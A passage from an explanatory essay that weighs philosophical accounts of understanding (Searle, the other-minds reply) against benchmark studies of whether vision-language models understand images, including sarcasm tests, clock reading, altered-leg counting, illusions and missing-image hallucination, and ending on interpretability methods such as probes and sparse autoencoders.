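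On a **causal account**, what matters is whether Biscuit's presence in the picture caused the words. *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* (2025) argues that the real lesson of the Chinese Room is that we need to explain how a whole system can understand when the part that handles the symbols does not. It connects this with the question of how symbols become causally linked to the things they refer to. Swapping the photograph for one in which Biscuit is awake, and checking whether the answer changes, would test such a link better than one true sentence would. But understanding must take more than a causal link, because the photograph is also causally linked to Biscuit and understands nothing.

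A causal account also explains why a photograph is a picture of Biscuit in particular, which a description leaves out. If Biscuit had an identical twin, the model's sentence would be just as accurate for a photograph of the twin, and only the photograph's history would determine which of them it showed.

On a **consciousness-based account** such as Searle's, the description alone proves nothing about understanding, because a system could produce it without experiencing anything. Of the four accounts, only this one leaves open whether a system understands the picture even if it performs perfectly and has the right internal organisation and the right causes.

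Kim proposes dividing understanding into three dimensions instead of treating it as one thing that a system either has or lacks. The structural dimension is how well a system's internal states capture relations in the world, the self-modelling dimension is whether the system has access to those states, and the phenomenal dimension is experience. The man in Searle's room has plenty of experience but has captured almost nothing about the Chinese stories. A model might capture a lot about a picture without having any experience, so an accurate description is evidence about structure but not about experience. This clears up some confusion, but Searle would not accept that a system with structure and no experience had understood part of the picture.

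### The other minds reply

Some critics at Yale argued that Searle's only evidence that other people understand Chinese is what they say and do. If a computer can pass the same tests, they said, he should credit it with understanding as well, or else stop crediting other people. By the same argument, if Rosa's sister and the model describe the photograph equally well, Rosa has no better evidence that her sister understands it than that the model does.

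Searle replied briefly in 1980 that the question was what he attributes to other people when he says they have mental states, not how he knows they have them. He argued that he must be attributing more than running a program and producing the right output, because the Chinese Room has both without the mental state. He added that a science of the mind has to assume that minds exist and can be known, just as physics does with physical objects.

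This answers someone who thinks that understanding *is* the right behaviour. It is less effective against a critic who only asks what evidence Searle would accept. Other people have brains like his but, as with the robot, that likeness only gives him better evidence about people and does not show that a model has no experience.

*Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) argues that people who are convinced that AI systems are conscious and people who are convinced that they are not make the same mistake of trying to settle a question about first-person experience with third-person evidence. The difficulty does not come from AI systems being exotic. If the paper is right, and if understanding a picture requires experience, then no test of a model's descriptions could show whether it understands the picture.

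One response is that understanding does not require experience. The blogger Andy Masley defends this view in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* (2026). He uses Block's distinction between phenomenal consciousness, which is what it is like to have an experience, and access consciousness, which is information being available to many parts of a mind at once. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly do not depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they depend on access consciousness, which current models can replicate. He does not claim that the models have phenomenal consciousness. On this view, a model could understand that Biscuit is asleep, and use this in conversation, without there being anything it is like for the model to look at him.

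Masley compares understanding with lifting. Only people and animals used to lift things, but nobody objects to saying that a forklift lifts a crate. However, the comparison assumes that understanding, like lifting, is just a matter of producing the right result, which is the point in dispute. Anything that raises a crate has lifted it, but a robot that winces and says "ouch" may not be in pain. Searle thinks understanding is more like pain, so he can agree that forklifts lift crates and still deny that AI models understand.

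Medical practice gives Masley some support. To find out whether a patient recognises a drawing, neurologists ask him to name it, show how he would use the object, or group it with related ones. These tests don't measure experience, and a patient who has vivid experiences but fails them all has not recognised the drawing. But neurologists can assume their patients are conscious, so they have never had to decide whether passing the tests would be enough for something that might not be.

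## What is the Visual Room argument, and do its experiments support it?

In 2025, two overlapping teams, both including Yazhou Zhang of Tianjin University, argued for an image version of Searle's thought experiment, which they call the Visual Room. They argue that a model may describe every detail of an image and still not understand it. Searle offered no data for his argument. The two teams tested vision-language models by asking them questions about images and scoring the answers, but the results address a different question from the one their thought experiment raises.

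### Sarcasm in a sealed room

Zhang and colleagues set out the thought experiment in May 2025. An operator in a sealed room follows rules to turn images into descriptions. He has manuals for describing shapes, colours, objects and facial expressions, and an instruction book that stands for the model. He can also hand out a verdict, such as "this is sarcasm" or "this is not sarcasm", instead of a description.

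People outside the room conclude that it can describe complicated images and even recognise sarcasm and metaphor. Zhang and colleagues reply that the operator has no idea what anyone meant to convey with the images.

In *Visual Room 2.0*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) repeat the story and conclude that "seeing is not understanding". The paper first appeared in November 2025.

If the operator receives the image as numbers, as a model does, the Visual Room differs from the Chinese Room mainly because its operator has to judge whether something is sarcastic. Searle's operator answers questions about what happened in a story, while the Visual Room's operator also has to judge what somebody meant. Both teams built their tests around judgements of this kind.

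### A thousand posts from Reddit

Zhang and colleagues wanted sarcasm labels that came from the people who had been sarcastic, so they accepted a Reddit post as sarcastic only if its author had tagged it as sarcasm or irony. These posts came from the forums r/sarcasm, r/irony and r/satire. The posts without sarcasm came from forums such as r/love, r/cute and r/happy. After an expert removed the unclear cases, 924 images and 100 videos remained, each with the text its author had posted alongside it. About half the posts were sarcastic.

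The researchers also had annotators write a description of each image without seeing the text. They then asked each model for its own description and compared the two. If S is the annotators' description and Ŝ is the model's, the score is:

similarity(Ŝ, S) = ½ × similarity<sub>vectors</sub>(Ŝ, S) + ½ × similarity<sub>judge</sub>(Ŝ, S)

Half of the score comes from a program that turns both descriptions into vectors, or lists of numbers, and compares them, much as CLIP compares an image with a caption. The other half comes from a language model, Claude 3.7, which was also one of the models tested. An image description counts as correct if the average reaches 0.8. The threshold for videos is lower, but the paper gives it as 0.65 in one place and 0.7 in another.

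They then measured what they call the perception–cognition gap, which is the share of wrong sarcasm verdicts among the images a model has described correctly:

gap = P(wrong verdict | similarity ≥ 0.8)

Six models took the image test. GPT-4V described 90.4 percent of the images correctly, Claude 3.7 Sonnet 88.3 percent, and DeepSeek-VL, the weakest, 56.1 percent. Of the images each model described correctly, GPT-4V gave the wrong verdict on 11.4 percent, Gemini 2.0 Flash on 10.4 percent, and DeepSeek-VL on 27.4 percent. This error rate averaged 17.1 percent across the six models and two prompts, one a plain question and the other an instruction to reason in steps. The models did slightly worse on average when told to reason in steps.

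Two other models did very badly on the video test. They described only 34 and 27 of the 100 videos correctly, and got the sarcasm wrong in 71.9 and 51.8 percent of those. Random guessing would be wrong half the time, and these percentages are not very reliable because they come from so few videos.

Zhang and colleagues also tested models on 100 posts from a humour forum. Among the posts they described correctly, GPT-4V and Claude 3.7 Sonnet misjudged whether the post was humorous about 12 percent of the time. The researchers concluded that current models remain "far from achieving true semantic understanding".

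### Errors in a room that makes none

Searle stipulated that the Chinese Room's operator answers as well as a native speaker, so there are no mistakes to count. The Visual Room, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, makes no mistakes either. It judges sarcasm correctly, but they say its operator still understands nothing.

Their experiment counts a wrong verdict as a failure to understand, and so a right one as a success, which conflicts with the thought experiment. If a correct verdict is no evidence of understanding, a model that made no errors would show no more understanding than one that erred 17.1 percent of the time, and there was no reason to count errors. If it is evidence, then the six models understood about 83 percent of the posts whose images they had described correctly, and the operator's correct verdicts are evidence of understanding too, contrary to the thought experiment.

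A defender could say that frequent errors suggest a model is following rules without grasping their point, because somebody who only follows rules will probably go wrong on unusual cases that the rules do not cover. This is reasonable to investigate, but it is a claim about the limits of particular models, and a better model could refute it. Li and colleagues tested four sizes of one model, Qwen3-VL, and found that scores on questions about meaning rose from 0.65 for the smallest to 0.75 for the largest, while scores on questions about what is visible rose only from 0.80 to 0.84. By the standard of their test, the largest model understands more than the smallest, though Searle would say that neither understands anything.

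People misjudge sarcasm too, and nobody concludes from this that they are manipulating symbols without understanding them. So no error rate can show that models are in the position of the room's operator.

### What the joke adds to the picture

Sarcasm depends on what someone means rather than on what a picture shows. A stranger can understand what Rosa's photograph of Biscuit shows without getting the joke about the "No dogs" sign. If understanding means getting the joke, "seeing is not understanding" is true, but it is equally true of people, and it leaves open whether a model that describes the beach understands that it is a beach.

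The sarcasm often depends on a picture's caption. One of Zhang and colleagues' examples is a photograph of a laptop with a blue error screen, posted with the words "Best laptop ever!" The photograph isn't sarcastic on its own, so a model has to work out how it relates to the caption.

Some of the posts may contain no sarcastic remark. By the researchers' classification, the most common type in their collection was situational irony, at 31.6 percent, ahead of verbal irony at 27.2 percent. Situational irony, such as a fire station burning down, does not require anyone to mean anything by it. A person can recognise it from the scene and some knowledge of what fire stations are for. The collection therefore mixes tests of whether a model understands intended meaning with tests of how well it understands the scene.

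The threshold for a "correct" description causes a related problem. A description of Rosa's photograph that covered the dog, the sand, the sea and the weather but left out the sign might still score 0.8. If the model then failed to recognize the irony, the test would count this as correct perception without understanding, although the model had missed the detail that made the picture funny. Zhang and colleagues attributed most of GPT-4V's errors to misreading the context (83.2 percent), misunderstanding emotions (73.2 percent) or lacking common sense (72.6 percent), with many errors in more than one category. They do not report how often the description left out something the joke depended on.

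Zhang and colleagues' best evidence comes from three edited posts. When they changed "Best laptop ever!" to "Worst laptop ever!", the post became an ordinary complaint, but GPT-4V and Claude 4 still called it sarcastic. They also edited a two-part picture in which an audience is unwilling to work in factories. In the edited version everyone raises a hand to volunteer, which removes the sarcasm, but both models still called it sarcastic. These examples suggest that the models were responding to the general look of a sarcastic post, though Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that three posts are too few to measure anything.

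### What the words gave away

A model could also do well on this test without understanding sarcasm, because the sarcastic posts and the others came from different forums. A photograph of a kitten with an affectionate caption is much more likely to come from r/cute than from r/satire. A model that had learned what people usually post in such forums could often guess right from the subject alone.

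Zhang and colleagues also ran the test with either the image or the text removed. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts on the image posts.

| Model | Image and text | No image | No text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 85.6 | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 85.4 | 80.1 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 82.0 | 79.3 | 59.2 |
| Qwen-VL-Plus | 81.3 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| GLM-4V-Plus | 79.5 | 79.7 | 71.3 |
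| DeepSeek-VL | 65.2 | 68.6 | 68.6 |
| Average | 79.8 | 76.4 | 65.2 |

Without the image, GPT-4V's score fell by nine percentage points, but the average drop across models was about three, and two models did slightly better. Scores fell much further without the text. It is unclear from the paper whether the models without an image still received the annotators' written description of it. If they did, these scores show how well a model can do when a good description replaces the picture. If they did not, the models could reach most of the verdicts from a caption of about ten words. Either way, the models did nearly as well on average without the picture, so the test is a poor way to find out whether they understand pictures.

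Zhang and colleagues noticed something similar when DeepSeek-VL and the two video models judged sarcasm correctly more often than they described the scene correctly. They suggested that models may exploit superficial cues or biases in the collection, and took this as support for the Visual Room argument. But this possibility also casts doubt on the better models' correct verdicts, on which the whole measurement depends.

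### Six questions about each picture

Li and colleagues tried to separate seeing from understanding more carefully. They started with 2,000 Reddit posts from forums for sad, happy, humorous and sarcastic material, and kept 350 after removing images that were mostly text or showed only a single object. For each image they wrote six questions, which makes 2,100 in all. Three concern what they call perception:

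- at the low level, attributes such as colour and shape;
- at the middle level, objects, written words and the type of scene;
- at the high level, a description of the whole scene.

The other three concern cognition:

- at the low level, whether a text matches the image, or what action it shows;
- at the middle level, emotion, sarcasm and humour;
- at the high level, causes, intentions and social relationships.

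The scene description is a short written answer, which the researchers marked by its similarity to a reference that Claude 4 had drafted and a person had checked. The other five questions are multiple choice. Ten models answered every question three times, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and two small models with about seven billion weights each. Their average scores, in percent, were:

| | Low | Middle | High | Average |
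|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | 85.34 | 82.89 | 69.03 | 79.09 |
| Cognition | 82.25 | 69.90 | 61.15 | 71.10 |
| Cognition, when all perception answers were correct | 82.34 | 71.21 | 60.78 | 71.44 |

Li and colleagues highlight the eight-point difference between 79.09 and 71.10. They also note that when models answered all the perception questions about an image correctly, they still failed 28.6 percent of the cognition questions about it.

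In one example, a cartoon of a dog, GPT-5 correctly reported the dog's cheerful expression and the joyful tone of the dialogue but missed the sadness that the events implied. In another cartoon, it correctly reported which of two characters was crying but did not grasp the emotional meaning of the other's suicide attempt. Both are recognisable failures to understand a story.

The eight-point difference is harder to interpret, because the two sets of questions may not be equally difficult. The models did better on low-level cognition (82.25) than on high-level perception (69.03). Easier questions about feelings or harder ones about shapes might have removed or reversed the difference. The border between the two sets is also debatable. The test counts recognising a dog as perception but recognising that the dog is running as cognition, though the image shows both.

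### Does it help to see correctly?

The bottom row of the table is more surprising than the difference between the other two rows. When models had made no perception mistakes about the image, they answered 71.44 percent of the cognition questions correctly, only slightly more than their 71.10 percent overall. Li and colleagues conclude that cognition does not depend causally on perception.

This doesn't follow, because the researchers only selected images that the models had already got right, and did not change what the models could see. There are at least two other explanations. The perception questions might concern details that don't matter to the cognition questions, as the colour of Biscuit's fur doesn't matter to the joke about the sign. Or the models might have answered the cognition questions largely from the text of the post and the wording of the choices. The earlier test without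 images makes this a serious possibility, but Li and colleagues do not report testing their own questions without images.

They also compared average scores across the ten models. Models with higher perception scores tended to have higher cognition scores (a correlation of 0.81), but the correlation between the two rankings was only 0.15. They infer that the abilities vary together without one causing the other. Nine of the models averaged between about 79 and 85 percent on perception, and the small DeepSeek model averaged about 65 percent. That one model accounts for much of the high correlation, and the other nine scored too close together for their order to mean much.

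An experiment in the appendix is hard to reconcile with Li and colleagues' claim that cognition does not depend on perception. They asked each model the six questions in order and let it see its earlier answers. Most models improved, some by as much as 15 percent on high-level cognition, though Gemini 2.0 Flash got worse. Li and colleagues write that step-by-step questions about perception improved the models' comprehension.

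The appendix does not settle the matter, because each model had also answered two easier questions about meaning before the hardest one. The gain might come from those, or from hints in the questions about which details were important. But the appendix does show that the models could overcome some of their failures when led to the answer. Li and colleagues suggest that the models cannot break a hard question into parts unaided. Longer reasoning alone did not provide this ability. Versions of Qwen3-VL that reason at length before answering scored about half a point lower on cognition than the ordinary versions.

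Zhang and colleagues' figures also suggest that perceiving an image correctly helps a model judge it. When asked a plain question, the six models gave the right verdict on 79.8 percent of all the images and on about 84 percent of those they had described correctly.

### How often do people miss sarcasm?

Neither team reports how well people do on the same questions, so we can't tell whether 17.1 or 28.6 percent is high. A person who looks at a stranger's post without knowing which forum it came from will sometimes get it wrong. Li and colleagues' three annotators agreed well but not perfectly, scoring 0.73 on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

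A later study does include people. Mukhametsharip, Demberg and Suresh (2026), in *PragMatch*, start from the fact that a sarcastic caption and a caption that somebody has attached to the wrong picture both clash with what the picture shows, but only the sarcastic one clashes on purpose. They took 1,000 images from an existing collection of sarcastic posts and gave each one three captions. For Rosa's photograph, these might be:

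1. "Great to see everyone respecting the rules", which is sarcastic;
2. "A brown dog lies asleep next to a sign", which is literal;
3. "A brown dog swims across a lake", which simply doesn't match.

A model has to label only the sarcastic caption as sarcastic. Because the captions share a picture, it can't succeed by recognising the sort of picture people post with sarcastic remarks.

Two human annotators judged 400 of the pairs. They rejected every mismatched caption and 93.5 percent of the literal ones, but recognised only 71.5 percent of the sarcastic ones. Their error rate on the sarcastic and mismatched captions combined was 14.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues used different posts, and their labels came from the authors, so the figures are not directly comparable. Still, if attentive people are wrong 14.2 percent of the time on a similar task, an error rate of 17.1 percent seems much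 weaker evidence of missing understanding.

Mukhametsharip and colleagues first tested four open models with seven or eight billion weights. Three of them answered "no" to nearly everything, rejecting 97 to 99 percent of the mismatched captions but recognising only 8 to 14 percent of the sarcastic ones. The researchers also examined the probabilities behind the answers of one of the three, Qwen2.5-VL-7B. It gave "yes" a relatively higher probability for a sarcastic caption than for a mismatched one about 90 percent of the time, yet its final answer was almost always "no". So a wrong verdict on sarcasm does not prove that a model has no information about it.

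In this test, the style of the captions reveals the answer, as the source of the posts did in Zhang and colleagues' work. People wrote the sarcastic captions and models wrote the others. A small classifier that saw only the captions sorted them correctly 99.6 percent of the time. Three of the four models also did better at telling sarcastic from mismatched captions without the image.

To get around this, Mukhametsharip and colleagues edited individual captions. They added cues such as "lol" or a hashtag to mismatched captions, or a claim about words that did not appear in the picture. Three annotators judged that 94 percent of a sample of edits left the right answer unchanged. The models' answers changed more often. LLaVA-v1.6-7B rejected 85.9 percent of the mismatched captions before editing, but only 9.4 percent once they contained a false claim about words in the picture, which it could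 have checked against the picture. In another case, models identified the comic contrast between formal clothes and a beach, but called the caption sarcastic only after the researchers added "lol".

A larger open model, Qwen3-VL-32B, did much better, and on the plain test it performed about as well as people. It scored 86.5 percent on the sarcastic and mismatched captions, against 85.8 percent for the human annotators. It got all three captions right for 63.7 percent of the images, against 67.5 percent for people. Unlike the smaller models, it did not do better without the image. It was still sensitive to added cues, and caption style may have helped it. The strongest models at the end of 2026 are considerably more capable, so these results probably understate how well current models handle sarcasm.

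### Slang and mice that chase cats

Some tests of the strongest recent models concern other kinds of unexpected meaning. Huxiu's *1350张图后 GPT-6 Astra险胜* (2026), a report on a Chinese technology site, describes a game in which nine models each wrote code to draw 150 words or phrases and guessed what the other models' drawings showed. The game produced 1,350 drawings and 11,961 guesses. GPT-6 Astra came first with 75.5 points, barely ahead of Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5.1.

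Scores ranged from 70 to 87 points for ordinary words but never exceeded 34 for phrases that reverse what people expect. No model guessed "a cat cleaning up a person's mess", and most of the guesses for "a mouse chasing a cat" were wrong. The models also took slang literally. Every model drew soldiers in camouflage for "special-forces tourism", Chinese slang for rushing through as many sights as possible in a short trip.

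The results don't show whether the drawer or the guesser was at fault, and none of the phrases is ironic. According to Huxiu, when a drawing was at all unclear, the guessers fell back on the usual answer, in which cats chase mice. If that is right, even these models' descriptions partly reflect what pictures usually show. The models would then be getting the depicted content itself wrong, whereas the Visual Room argument assumes they get it right.

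### The watch problem

Li and colleagues open their paper with an example in which GPT-5 describes a photograph of a Longines watch in detail, including its brown leather strap, but wrongly gives the time as 10:09. In another example, a request for an image of a wristwatch showing exactly six o'clock produces a watch showing a different time. They argue that models can list the parts of a watch but cannot combine them to tell the time.

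Drawing a watch is a different skill from understanding a picture of one. Some patients with agnosia can draw what they cannot recognise, and many people can tell the time from a watch they could not draw. A more ordinary explanation for the drawing failure is that image generators learn from advertising photographs, which nearly always show watches set to about ten past ten.

In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image generators for pictures of three identical clocks. When he specified no time, 67 percent of the images had all three clocks at 10:10. He then asked for clocks at 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. The 20 most current models got all three right in 34 percent of the images. Describing the position of the hands in words did not help, but supplying a drawing of the correct dial raised the figure to 75 percent.

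In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tested four older generators. Fewer than 1 percent of the clocks these generators drew had both hands within six degrees of the requested position. The generators also could not reliably draw a requested fraction of a pizza, and tended to draw a whole pizza or an ordinary slice instead. Further training on pictures of clocks, with the time given in words, made no difference. When the researchers instead supplied the angles of the hands as numbers, one generator got 63 to 78 percent of clocks right, depending on who or what read them. The generators' difficulty was therefore largely in turning an exact quantity in a sentence into a picture, and more suitable training greatly reduced it.

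Reading a clock is closer to what Li and colleagues wanted to test, and in 2025 models were very bad at it. In September of that year, Alek Safar published ClockBench, a test with 180 clock faces. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models can't reliably read the clock* reports that the leading models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, scored 13.3 and 8.4 percent, while people scored 89.1 percent. The best model score had risen to 50.1 percent in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Illingworth's *AI Has No Idea What Your Week Costs* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol Max had reached 66.7 percent by September 2026, compared with 90.7 percent for people.

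More reasoning did not always help models read clocks either. On an earlier leaderboard, ClockBench's *Visual Reasoning Benchmark*, the ordinary version of the largest Qwen3-VL model read 39.4 percent of the clocks correctly, while its reasoning version read only 14.4 percent correctly.

The time on a clock face is part of what the picture shows, so a model that can't read it has not described every detail of the picture. Under Li and colleagues' own division, this is a failure of perception. It is evidence against their premise that the models see well, not an example of seeing without understanding. The eight-point difference also depended heavily on the choice of questions. GPT-5 answered about 76 percent of their cognition questions correctly but read only 8.4 percent of Safar's clocks correctly. If the perception questions had been about clocks, GPT-5 would have seemed far better at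 understanding than at seeing.

A model may give the correct time without reading the clock. *Do Vision-Language Models Measure Up?* (2025) tests models on clocks, ammeters and other instruments, and reports that many models tend to answer "10:10" whatever time the clock shows. The test therefore includes few clocks that show 10:10, since a model could get those right by giving its usual answer. GPT-5 answered 10:09 for the Longines watch. It may have read the hands, but a model that ignored them and only recognised a watch in a typical product photograph would have given almost the same answer.

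## Do models rely on the picture, and what do they represent inside?

An answer such as GPT-5's 10:09 is not enough by itself to tell whether the model read the picture or guessed. An investigator has to change or remove the picture and see whether the answer changes.

In Berlin in the early 1900s, a horse named Clever Hans answered sums by tapping his hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer. Hans had been watching for small movements that people made unintentionally when he reached the right number. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell treats a horse like Hans as a warning for people who test AI.

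### Pictures that nobody supplied

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, wrote 200 questions that each refer to a picture, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray shows. They gave these to the leading models of late 2025 without the pictures, and counted how often a model confidently described visual details without mentioning that it had no image. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and the other models did so more than 60 percent of the time on average. With extra instructions of the kind testers commonly use, most did so 90 to 100 percent of the time. The models made up details such as licence plate numbers and expiry dates. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of missing medical image, it named a disease more often than not.

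The researchers also removed the pictures from six widely used tests of visual understanding. Four models kept, on average, 70 to 80 percent of the accuracy they had with the pictures. Some of this is luck, since random guessing is right a fifth or a quarter of the time on most multiple-choice questions. But the wording of the questions also contains many clues to the answers. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same test, it beat the leading vision-language models and beat radiologists by more than 10 percent on average.

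Without a photograph, a model can answer only from the question and what it already knows, so on a functional account these results count against understanding in the cases they cover. They do not show that models ignore the pictures they do receive, and the researchers do not claim this. People with Anton syndrome, who are blind after brain damage but don't realise it, also describe things they cannot see, but that does not show that sighted people are guessing.

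A further experiment gives better evidence about whether models use the pictures they are given. The researchers removed from each of three tests every question that any of three models had answered correctly without the picture, which left about a quarter of the questions. On the remaining questions in MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level subjects, Gemini 3 Pro got 72.8 percent right with the pictures and GPT-5.1 got 67.1 percent. Neither model had answered any of these correctly without the pictures, so the pictures must account for most of the improvement.

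The result was very different for MicroVQA, a test about microscope images. GPT-5.1 fell from 61.5 percent on the full test to 15.4 percent on the remaining questions, which is worse than guessing at random among five answers. We would expect this if the model often makes the same wrong guess with the picture as without it. So a model can rely on pictures in one subject and mostly guess in another, and its overall score does not show which it is doing.

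Models also give confident answers when the picture is blank or unrelated to the question. In *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026), 14 models did so in 57 to 75 percent of cases. The paper adds a check outside the model, which uses a CLIP encoder to measure how well the question matches the picture and withholds the answer if the match is poor. This reduced the rate to 7.5 percent.

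*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) describes a way to train the model itself. The trained model no longer answered questions about blank images. It still sometimes answered when given the wrong image, if it was a real one of the right kind, and it sometimes refused when given the right image. With Rosa's photograph, the first mistake would be answering a question about Biscuit from a picture of another dog.

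### Counting the legs

Another way to test whether a model is looking or guessing is to alter something familiar. In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to add a leg to pictures of 91 animals, producing three-legged birds and five-legged mammals. They asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3, how many legs each animal had. The models were right about 2 percent of the time, although they had answered every question about a sample of unaltered pictures correctly. On the whole test, which also included altered logos, flags and game boards, the models averaged 17 percent accuracy, and about three quarters of their answers would have been right for the familiar version.

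Newer models do much better on this test. *SABRE* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 60.3 percent, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro had averaged 16 percent. But on a similar new set of 600 altered images designed to expose weaknesses, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored only 22.3 percent.

Two other groups compared ordinary and altered pictures. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) covers several subjects, including counting. Alzahrani, Bin Hemid and colleagues (2026), in *CounterCount*, made 554 pairs of pictures that differ only in how many of one part they show, such as a rabbit with two ears and the same rabbit with four. They showed the pictures to people and to 16 models with reasoning switched off. The table shows the percentage of correct counts.

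| Test | Who answered | Ordinary pictures | Altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | GPT-5 | 93.2 | 15.1 |
| *Seeing What Is Actually There* | Claude Sonnet 4 | 84.1 | 19.5 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 47.5 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | Average of 16 models | 91.6 | 49.5 |
| Alzahrani and colleagues | People | 98.9 | 97.5 |

The figures for people are majority votes among 25 viewers who saw each picture for a few seconds. A single viewer would probably do slightly worse, but the gap would still be very large. In Alzahrani and colleagues' study, 77 percent of the models' wrong answers about altered pictures were the usual number. The models gave the usual number for about two thirds of the pictures with a part removed, but for only 22 to 36 percent of those with a part added.

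Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the models must have recognised the parrot in the picture rather than getting the usual number from the animal's name. A model that answers that a five-legged dog has four legs has used the picture, but only to identify the animal as a dog. Rubens and Benson's patient had the opposite problem. He could describe the parts of a stethoscope without recognising it.

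Warning the models that some pictures had been altered raised their average score on altered pictures by only 4.3 points. Letting four of the models reason before answering raised it by 3.8 points.

### A pirate with an eagle on his shoulder

The most recent models do far better at identifying an object than at counting its parts. In *Believing Is Seeing*, Vankadaru and DuTell (2026) used strange pictures from an existing collection, such as one of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. They first asked a model to complete a sentence about the scene without the picture, and kept only the cases where it gave the expected answer, such as "parrot". Then they showed it the picture.

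GPT-6.1 Sol followed the picture in 90 percent of these cases, Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 92 percent and Gemini 4 Argon in 95 percent. Eleven open models, most older and smaller, followed it in 64 to 82 percent. The figures for the three newest models leave out the 10 to 12 percent of replies that named neither the expected object nor the pictured one, and some of those may have been mistakes.

Blurring the pictures reduced the rates to 76, 84 and 91 percent. When the researchers cropped the picture to the surprising object, the models usually still named it. When they cropped it to a different area of the same size, the models gave the answer that matched the original picture only 30 to 51 percent of the time.

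Each of these models had shown that it expected a parrot, but answered "eagle" because of what was in the picture. Functional and causal accounts of understanding both require this kind of dependence. Counting legs is harder partly because the extra leg is a small detail on an animal that otherwise looks normal. The two results are compatible and suggest that current models usually get the main objects right but are less reliable about details that contradict what they have learned.

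### Fake illusions and misleading diagrams

Optical illusions make it hard to tell whether a model is relying on the picture, because its training text includes descriptions of them. In *The Illusion-Illusion* (2024), the psychologist Tomer Ullman showed models pictures that resemble famous illusions but are not illusions, such as an ordinary duck, or circles that really do differ in size. Many models of the time misidentified them as illusions.

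Watanabe (2026), in *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder*, ran a more careful test on two current models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and the smaller Claude Haiku 5.5. Watanabe drew 300 new pictures of 25 illusions in three versions, one with the elements that cause the illusion, one with those elements reversed, and one without them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, these elements are the arrowheads, and reversing them makes the other line look longer.

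When Watanabe asked which line was *actually* longer, or the equivalent for other figures, the models rarely gave the illusory answer. Haiku without extended reasoning did so 13 percent of the time, and the other settings 3 percent or less. When asked which line *looked* longer, the models mostly gave the illusory answer, even after being told in the prompt that the lines were equal. Sonnet with reasoning chose the side people would choose in 85 percent of the cases where it named a side. Reversing the elements also reversed the side people would choose, so Sonnet's answers depended on the drawing and not just on recognising a famous figure.

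For several other figures, recognition alone seems to explain the models' answers. These answers described movement, a spiral or a triangle in 90 to 100 percent of the versions from which Watanabe had removed the cause of the illusion. With some illusions, current models therefore still make the mistake that Ullman described.

People go on seeing an illusion after they learn the truth. In 1999, Pylyshyn took this as evidence of an early stage of vision that beliefs do not affect. The models' answers persist too, but this is weaker evidence that they have such a stage. Watanabe did not test people, and points out that the models may just have learned how people describe these figures.

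Someone who knows biology can often answer questions about a food web diagram without following the arrows that connect animals to what they eat. *Do Vision-Language Models Really Understand Visual Language?* (Hou, Giledereli and colleagues, 2024) compared real diagrams with artificial ones that connected random things, so that background knowledge wouldn't help. On the artificial diagrams, nine models from 2024 identified written labels correctly 87.5 percent of the time, but identified which labels an arrow connected only 58.9 percent of the time. They did better with real diagrams. When the arrows contradicted common knowledge, the models tended to ignore them.

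Their best models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, are several generations old. MMMU-Pro also contains many diagrams and charts, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 67 and 73 percent on questions they could not guess, which suggests that later models read such material much better.

### How researchers read and change the numbers

These tests examine the model from outside, as Searle's visitors examine the room. Researchers can also look inside the model, because they can record every number it calculates, but it is difficult to work out what the numbers represent. In a model such as LLaVA, each image token is a list of about 4,000 numbers, and the list changes from layer to layer.

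A probe is a small program that learns to predict some fact about the picture from a model's internal numbers. Vo and colleagues trained probes on the image encoders of vision-language models, and the probes got the number of legs right 95 percent of the time. So the encoders registered the extra legs, even though models like these ignored them. A probe shows only that the information is present in a form that is easy to extract. The pixel values also contain this information, but no simple weighted sum of them is likely to give the number of legs.

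Another way is to compare an image token with the lists of numbers that represent words in the model, using the kind of similarity score that CLIP uses to match images with captions.

A third method, the sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite every list as a sum of a few ingredients from a very large stock:

h ≈ f<sub>1</sub>d<sub>1</sub> + f<sub>2</sub>d<sub>2</sub> + … + f<sub>m</sub>d<sub>m</sub>

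Each d is a fixed list of numbers, called a feature, and each f measures how strongly that feature is present. Nearly all the f's are zero for any one token. If f<sub>7</sub> is large whenever the token covers part of a dog, researchers may call d<sub>7</sub> a dog feature.

To test whether the model uses the information they have read from its internal numbers, researchers change that information and let the calculation continue. In steering, they add a multiple α of a feature d to the list of numbers h, so that h becomes h + αd. They can also remove part of the calculation, or replace some of the numbers with those the model computes for another picture.

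### What image tokens encode

Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, compared image tokens with words in context. They ran about three million short captions through the language model and stored the list of numbers it produced for each word at several layers. For each image token, they then found the words whose stored lists were most similar to the token's own. One token from a photograph of a building was closest to the word "stories" in a phrase about a building with many stories.

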